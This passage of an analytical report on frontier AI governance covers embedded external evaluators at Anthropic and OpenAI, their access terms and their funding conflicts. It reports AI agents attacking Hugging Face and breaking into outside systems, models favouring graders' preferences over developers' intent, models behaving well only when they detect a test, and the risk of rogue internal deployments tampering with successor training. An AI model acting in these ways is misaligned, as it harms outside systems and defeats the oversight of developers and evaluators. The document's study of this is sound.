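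A monopoly could also concentrate power dangerously. Whoever controlled MAGIC would have the world's most capable AI, and its secrecy rules would make abuses hard to discover. Outsiders would have no competing developer's models for comparison, and a scientist who warned the public might go to prison. Supporters can fairly answer that a few companies already hold much of this power without a treaty to restrain them. CFG's expert boards and member votes are a partial remedy, but MAGIC has no comparable design. Without one, it is hard to tell whether MAGIC would reduce this danger or just move it from companies to governments.

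LawZero avoids some of these problems because it claims no authority over anyone else. It chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure. But governments now provide most of its known funding, and they could press it to put their industries or armed forces ahead of safety.

The best-supported objection to public projects is that they will arrive too late. Sixteen months passed between von der Leyen's proposal and the launch of RAISE in November 2025. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of software task that AI can complete would grow about twentyfold in that time. The best reply is that governments could take over existing laboratories, or ban large training runs first and then spend years designing the institution that would replace them. Either option would be much faster than building a new CERN, but would require governments to confront the companies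 they now hope will make their economies grow.

### When a public project is another frontier developer

Public ownership alone doesn't make a project an alternative to building frontier AI. If EUROPA or one of SPRIND's laboratories caught up with the leading companies, it would be another competitor and give them another reason to hurry. Its staff might be more careful, but they would be making the same bet as Anthropic's founders. CFG's center could also become a competitor, since CFG wants it to be able to advance the most capable AI one day.

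MAGIC would also build frontier AI, but it would replace the competing developers instead of joining them. Replacing them depends on the ban. If a country created MAGIC's laboratory before other countries had agreed to stop, the laboratory would be a national frontier developer with unusually good security.

Apertus and public computing programs are clearer alternatives, because they support research without pushing the frontier forward, but they can't do much to control the leading companies. LawZero is more ambitious, and for now it is also an alternative, because it is trying to build a system that predicts instead of acting. That could change, since LawZero says it is already studying how to build agents on top of Scientist AI, and its safety proof doesn't cover those agents. A good Predictor would also be valuable to anyone trying to build a more capable agent, because planning depends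 on predicting what each action would do. Someone who joins LawZero to avoid building dangerous AI therefore has good reason to ask who will be able to use the Predictor, and what LawZero would do if the Predictor worked but the agents built on it did not prove safe.

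## What developers know that outsiders do not

Someone who joins LawZero can examine the system LawZero is building. People who try to influence Anthropic or OpenAI from outside have to judge the companies' models and decisions, but they mostly can't see the models or learn the reasons for the decisions. In the autumn of 2026 both companies gave a few outsiders access, and the results suggest how much access can reveal.

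### What only the developer sees

A developer has five kinds of information that outsiders lack:

- It has internal models, which its staff may use long before the public can, or which it may never release.
- It knows what data it used to train a model, which behavior it rewarded, and what it changed when something went wrong.
- It holds the records of incidents. Nobody but Anthropic could have searched its 481 million transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into outside systems.
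- It knows how its staff use AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders know this only because the company chose to publish it.
- It knows its plans. Anthropic has forecasts of how a future model will perform, and it has shown some of them to METR but not to the public.

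Answering some questions requires several of these pieces of information. For example, to judge whether a company is close to automating its own research, an outsider would need to know how good its internal models are, how much work its staff give them, and how quickly each model improves on the last.

Developers can also be wrong about their own models. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one, and OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An outsider told only what the company knew would have made the same mistakes, so evaluators want to search the records themselves.

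### Why a finished model reveals too little

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, the last of the copies (checkpoints) that a developer saves during training. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

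One problem is that staff may give a model real work on the company's own computers months before its release. If the model is misaligned, it could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training before any outsider has tested it.

Much of the risk also depends on the company, including whether its monitors cover all of its agents and whether its staff respond to alarms within minutes or ignore them. The same model could be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another, so an evaluator couldn't judge the risk just by questioning the model.

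Finally, a finished model may behave well only because it recognizes a test, and earlier checkpoints can help with this problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports, from Apollo's work with OpenAI on reward-seeking, that models can come to favor a grader's preferences even over what OpenAI's leaders say they want. An evaluator with a series of checkpoints and a record of the rewards can look for the training that encouraged this behavior.

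### From promises to agreements

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to what its own employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12 (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor makes it public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often allow software companies a similar delay, because attackers could use an unrepaired flaw. The delay also lets a company announce the problem and the fix together.

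Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could keep it by letting an auditor examine a single safeguard.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. By then, METR's staff had spent two months at the company studying how fast its research was moving. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

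OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
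- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. This work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent information.

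### The terms

The table compares METR's study of research speed at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks, from August 12 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems seen | Data on released and unreleased models, compute, staffing and use of AI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
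| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews | Approved employees, and others once OpenAI knows | On-site work by a team that OpenAI approves |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove anything non-public | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, including evidence | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public material, and no results on internal models may appear |
| Escalation and recourse | METR may tell the public if redactions affected its findings | Apollo may tell the public how limits affected its conclusions | Transluce may appeal to executives and a board committee, and publish what OpenAI refused |

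Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't get the records, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. However, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

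Transluce will see at least one internal model, including its raw chain of thought, but is allowed to publish results only on released models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce discovers that an internal model deceives people, directors with authority over OpenAI will hear about it, but legislators and the public will not. Of all the terms in the table, the ban on publishing results about internal models hurts the public the most, because outsiders know least about those models.

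### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

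OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

This defense has some merit, since an evaluator who wants to know whether one training run rewarded deception needs the data from that run, and thousands of office messages might add little. But Von Arx argues that employees tell evaluators about problems the evaluators would not have thought to look for. The Hugging Face investigation also showed the risk of relying on data that OpenAI selects.

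Mowshowitz was glad the program existed, because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, and thought it plausibly satisfied the White House accord. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was also disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks continued.

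If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do what it set out to do. It had planned to check four claims about subversion, in which a model works against its developers' control:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Part of one model's training can provide evidence on whether that training encouraged subversion. To learn what models have done inside OpenAI, Apollo would need records of their work for the company's staff. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also concluded that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Chen used the word "initial," which leaves OpenAI room to widen the access later, and Apollo had always planned to work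 in two stages.

Apollo could complain because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Outsiders therefore heard about the dispute less than three weeks after the program began, early enough for OpenAI to change course.

### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR's study at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most revealing product of embedded access so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

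METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence is based on Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

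METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got only 1.4. METR said the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

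### What a reader can conclude from the study

Anthropic gave METR internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, but before publication it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Safety advocates can hardly dismiss that reason, since a rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research might do the same. But the redactions also keep the public from checking how close Anthropic is to automating its research.

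In August, Anthropic publicly put the speedup below a factor of two. Readers can be fairly sure that this was more reassuring than its private report, whose central estimate was only just below two, though Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was arithmetically defensible but misleading, and METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

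The study also indicates how much outsiders miss when they track only public models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress jumping once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continuing at the old rate. That pattern no longer fits the data once the internal models are included. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

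Outsiders did have one good clue six weeks before the study, when Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was therefore surprised that METR's result surprised so many people. They may have discounted Anthropic's estimate because the company was selling the model, then believed METR when it reached a similar answer.

Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but research also requires people to choose problems and interpret confusing results, so the evidence does not show that Anthropic is about to automate all its research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's reasoning.

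The redacted evidence is not necessarily more alarming than the published evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz, however, reads METR as hinting that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to make.

### What the study set off

NPR reported that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation of companies that use AI to build more powerful AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the evidence without revealing it to rivals. Lorica thought the study made it more urgent for regulators to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

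Later that month OpenAI published its own data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. It isn't clear that METR's study at Anthropic influenced OpenAI's decision to publish. But because the data was public, METR could do this analysis without a desk at OpenAI or an approved list of contacts, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

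### What the law makes companies disclose

Laws give outsiders some information even when developers don't invite them in. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report incidents to the state and to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries cover much of what a test of a finished model would miss.

However, SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from California's public records law. The public will get only yearly, anonymized summaries of the incidents, starting in 2027. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that voters and legislators elsewhere never hear of. The law also depends on companies looking for incidents, because the reporting period starts only when a company discovers one. The fourth incident at Anthropic would have gone unreported for as long as nobody there noticed it.

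The Illinois audit won't necessarily fill this gap, because it doesn't guarantee auditors access to the training records and internal models that METR and Apollo want to examine. Verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act would see much more.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

Employees can tell outsiders what their companies will not, at some risk to themselves. Around the beginning of October 2026, about three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), says OpenAI told of an internal investigation that found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it suspected them of giving confidential material to an outside safety evaluator without approval. At least two of them, including Jasmine Wang, had worked on safety or alignment. The three then published a joint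 open letter giving their own account of what had happened inside the company.

An outsider would have to know what the researchers shared to judge whether the dismissals were fair, and OpenAI regards that information as confidential. A company has good reason to punish careless handling of its secrets, since a thief could do great harm with a model's weights. But other employees may conclude that talking to an evaluator could get them fired. OpenAI also requires Apollo to involve the company before any substantive talk with an unapproved employee, which is likely to make employees even more cautious.

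SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. The law protects them only if they report a grave danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to investigate. It does not mention independent evaluators. An employee who wants protection therefore has a reason to call a government lawyer, who may know little about AI, instead of an evaluator such as METR.

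Employees also talk to journalists anonymously. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

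OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Readers can't tell from the Axios report how many employees hold these fears, which models they mean, or what happened in the tests. Stories about a model too powerful to release can also work as advertising. Still, Axios heard similar concerns from two competing companies, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep such doubts to themselves. A leak like this is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is, but evaluators and legislators can use it to decide what to ask about next.

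### How much of the gap access closes

Evaluators embedded at a developer can learn much of what its staff know, but only about the question they came to study. After eleven weeks, METR's staff knew a great deal about the speed of research at Anthropic. They learned little from this about OpenAI, where METR's first assessment will concentrate on a single training run.

The public gains less. It now has an independent estimate it could not have made itself, a correction to a company's misleading statement, and a list of the kinds of evidence it is not allowed to see. It can't check most of the reasoning, so how much it gains depends largely on whether it trusts METR.

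Evaluators' findings also go out of date quickly. At the rate METR has measured, AI time horizons will more than double during Apollo's four-month pilot. By the time Apollo publishes its reports, OpenAI's staff may be using models that Apollo never tested.

All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR's staff would still understand how the company measures its own progress and could advise a legislator on what to demand, though they couldn't repeat the confidential figures. But they would know less about each new model, and within a year their estimate of research speed would be mostly out of date.

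A company that expelled an evaluator after a harsh finding would attract attention. It could avoid most of that attention by instead narrowing the evaluator's work, delaying data or approving fewer employees for interviews. Apollo's right to describe such limits and Transluce's plan to publish every request that OpenAI declines make these restrictions harder to hide, but neither gives the evaluators a way to obtain the missing data.

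## Dependence on developers for access, money and staff

An evaluator that needs a developer's consent to do its work has a reason to avoid offending that developer. Evaluators may also depend on developers for money, sometimes through donors who own shares in them. They may depend on them for staff too, because experts in frontier AI often move between the companies and the organizations that judge them. Other non-developers have similar ties. AISI tests models by agreement with developers, and Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action, the main electoral group for AI safety.

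### How dependence works without instructions

Evaluators who depend on a company for access can soften a report without being told to. Suppose an evaluator can't decide whether to call a gap in the company's monitoring "significant" or "minor". Both words are defensible, but "significant" may make the company less willing to share data next year. If the evaluator settles ten such doubts in the company's favor, the report will be softer without containing a false statement.

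A developer that chooses its evaluators can get favorable reports even if they are all honest. Some qualified evaluators judge risks more leniently than others, and if the developer invites back only the lenient ones, the later reports will all be lenient.

Money is more likely to affect the choice of topic. A nonprofit that depends on donations learns which proposals donors like and may stop making the others. Donors who own shares in a developer might pay for tests of its models but not for a campaign to stop it from training them, and the public would never hear about the campaign they declined to fund.

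The hope of a job at a developer influences individuals. Someone who wants to join OpenAI in two years has a reason to seem sensible to their potential interviewers, who may be the people whose work they are now checking.

Medical researchers have measured a bias of this kind. The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

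### Who pays the evaluators

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its November 2026 study of research speed but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyze data. Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce has similar terms for its pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI will cover computing, devices and workspace but won't pay Transluce or its staff. Free computing is less worrying than a fee because an evaluator can't pay salaries with it.

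Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price until the industry develops something better. It refuses any payment that depends on its results, and accepts no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Fees free Apollo from donors' preferences but give it a reason to keep its customers.

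Accenture has much closer commercial ties to the company it evaluates. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. Anthropic's minimum share is $200 million a year, about two days of its spending on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because pooled and government funding, which it said would be better, do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

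On the day of that announcement, more than 100 people called for stricter terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, a condition that Accenture seems not to meet. Financial auditors can face the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year in a fraud that the auditors had not stopped.

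In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main client. But the managers who run the partnership might still worry about losing it, and if Accenture judged a model unsafe, it would have to explain to its own clients why it had relied on that model.

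Goodfire, which will help OpenAI monitor training, has ties to two rival developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI later considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly refused to sell because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

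The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent. Still, Goodfire's investors know that its client, OpenAI, might one day pay billions of dollars for the company. If Anthropic has kept its shares, one of those investors competes with OpenAI. The amount OpenAI pays Goodfire for the assessment doesn't appear to be public.

### Donors with shares in developers

An evaluator that takes no fees needs donors, and many rich people who worry about AI got their money from AI companies. Transluce publishes unusually clear figures on its funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and another 6% from OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted personal gifts, and the companies themselves gave nothing.

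38% of Transluce's income came from people who worked for two of the companies it might evaluate. Under the international ethics code for accountants, if one publicly important client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, another accountant must review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client. The comparison is loose, since a group of employees can't withdraw their gifts as easily as one company can cancel a contract. But many of the employees probably own shares in their companies, and a damaging report could make them poorer.

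The 38% also leaves out some relevant money, because Transluce counts donors only if they worked for a developer when they gave. An outside investor in Anthropic would not count, nor would an engineer who left last month and kept a large shareholding, though both have the same financial interest in the company as an employee with equal shares.

Some of the largest donors to AI safety are outside investors in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps such links and repeatedly finds billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators. The map does not show how much money passes along each link.

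Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, which keeps them from profiting personally. However, a charity that holds a developer's shares can give away more money when the shares rise and less when they fall, so its grantees still benefit from the developer's success.

The sums could soon be much larger. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November. One percent of $5 billion, for example, would be $50 million, more than LawZero had raised before its government grants. These pledges will probably increase the share of AI safety funding that comes from people with a stake in a developer, though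 nobody appears to have published a figure for that share.

### Jobs, friendships and waiting periods

People move in both directions between AI developers and outside organizations. Joe Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, while Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Bak-Coleman found that a contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies METR was assessing. A former OpenAI consultant helped write a Transluce report on tests of one of OpenAI's models. No public count of such moves seems to exist, so it is hard to say whether these cases are typical.

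METR disclosed in its report that one of the evaluators in its November study at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company during the study. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many probably would, though the disclosure makes it easier for them to decide how much less.

Friendships may affect evaluators' independence as much as job offers do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's honesty but thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who normally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

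Such ties have long existed in AI safety. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about its 2017 grant to OpenAI that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president.

Evaluators have fairly strict rules on owning shares in AI developers. Transluce owns none and bars its staff from evaluating a company in which they, a spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest. Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest from the relevant evaluation.

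The rules on changing jobs are weaker. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes a checklist for evaluators. One question covers staff who also work for the developer they are evaluating or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses people who recently left the company or have an offer to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. An American accounting firm generally can't audit a company if a member of the firm's audit team has become a top financial executive there within the past year.

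*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends waiting periods for people moving between developers and evaluators in either direction. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so the idea has some support among evaluators. But a waiting period would hurt evaluators more in AI than in accounting, because few people know how frontier models are trained and many of them learned it at a developer. If an evaluator had to wait a year before using a former Anthropic engineer's knowledge of Anthropic, much of that knowledge would be out of date.

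A fairer rule might be stricter about people joining a developer than about people who have left one. Someone who has sold their Anthropic shares and left in protest has less reason to protect the company than someone who hopes to work there. An evaluator could take staff off an assessment as soon as they begin job talks with the developer being assessed.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, India. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

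They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The table compares the two systems with the situation in frontier AI.

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Donors or the developer |
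| Who repeats the measurements | Almost nobody | Other technicians, for a random sample | Almost nobody |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year | Reputation |

The researchers also sent technicians to measure pollution at plants under the old system, to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the technicians found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

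Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only at the plants under the new rules, so their honesty depended mostly on the terms of the job.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop compared with the differences among plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Gujarat later began assigning its auditors at random.

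### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that professionals can mislead regulators on a large scale when the companies they check can hire and fire them. This could also happen in Illinois, where a developer that can pick its own auditor will have the same advantage that a Gujarat plant had under the old system.

The result applies less directly to METR and Transluce, because neither takes fees from the companies. They depend on the companies for access, and the experiment didn't test that kind of dependence. A central pool of money would do little for an evaluator that still needed a company's invitation. There is also no evidence that METR or Transluce has invented a result, as the Gujarat auditors routinely did.

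Checking an AI evaluation would also be harder than checking a pollution audit, where a technician can return to the chimney with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. No standard instrument measures whether a model would sabotage its developer, and two careful evaluators could honestly disagree. A second team could still repeat part of an AI evaluation, for example by running a random sample of the first team's tests on the same model. This would catch invented results and careless mistakes but not blind spots that both teams share.

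Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding the pollution limit, which is partly why accurate reports reduced pollution. If METR reports that Anthropic has crossed a danger threshold, Anthropic still decides what to do next. Better incentives for evaluators would give the public better information, but might not change developers' behavior much without a regulator to act on it.

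Random assignment also works best when there are many auditors and plants. Only a few companies train frontier models and few organizations can assess them, so each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

### A warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for this part of the problem. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but since the 1970s the sellers of bonds have paid for most of them. A bank with a new security to sell could ask several agencies what rating they expected to give and then hire the most generous.

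Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few large banks gave credit rating agencies much of their business in mortgage securities. An agency that was too strict with one bank could lose many contracts. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its highest rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

The credit rating agencies erred partly because their clients paid them, but they also relied on poor models of the housing market, and many investors who had no stake in the ratings made the same mistake. The agencies had long argued that overly favorable ratings would hurt their business, which depended on a reputation for accuracy, but their need to keep that reputation didn't protect investors.

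Reputation may be an even weaker protection in AI. Homeowners began to default within a year or two of the mistaken ratings, which exposed the agencies' errors. An evaluator that wrongly accepts a developer's claim of low risk might look right for years, because most dangerous models will probably not cause a catastrophe.

In 2010, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, instead of letting sellers choose them. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 but never set up the board, so sellers still choose the agencies. A similar reform for AI would be easier to pass before developers and their auditors get used to choosing one another.

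### Ways to reduce dependence

The AEF-1 standard is the remedy furthest along in adoption. It prohibits a developer from having organizational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to its work. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

Bak-Coleman tests the checklist with an invented case. An evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still runs the company, and takes funding from the charity of their father, who has invested in it. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The standard also includes a general requirement to disclose conflicts, which an honest evaluator would follow, as METR did, but a standard should also work for evaluators who would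 prefer not to disclose them.

The standard also doesn't expressly stop a developer from controlling an organization that evaluates its rival. The evaluator would have to disclose that a rival owns shares in it, so Goodfire would have to report Anthropic's stake if it used AEF-1 while Anthropic still held shares. American heart specialists have a firmer rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

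Disclosure doesn't remove the dependence. A pool that every developer had to pay into could reduce the financial part, if someone other than the developers chose the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate funders from evaluators without making taxpayers pay. Even a levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would raise about $40 million a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. That would fund 80 evaluators if each cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and management. By comparison, Anthropic gave desks to six METR employees in October.

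Whoever runs the pool would have great influence over evaluators. Evaluators would have to please the developers as a group if developers appointed the pool's managers, or the government if a government ran it. The White House has already shown it is willing to decide who may test a model. A board with fixed terms and its own income would be better protected from both developers and government, though its members might still come from the same small field. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

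If a regulator assigned evaluators, developers could not seek out a lenient one. Because so few organizations are qualified, the regulator would need to rotate them and might have to combine staff from several. It could also assign a second team to repeat part of the work, as in Gujarat.

None of these measures would help an evaluator that the developer could still shut out. A legal right of access would let METR publish a harsh finding without risking its next assessment. The European Commission now has such a right for its own evaluations, and the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers one in the United States. Of these reforms, a right of access would most help nonprofits that already refuse fees, such as METR. Independent selection and payment matter more for auditors whom developers hire, such as those in Illinois.

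### Whether published criticism proves independence

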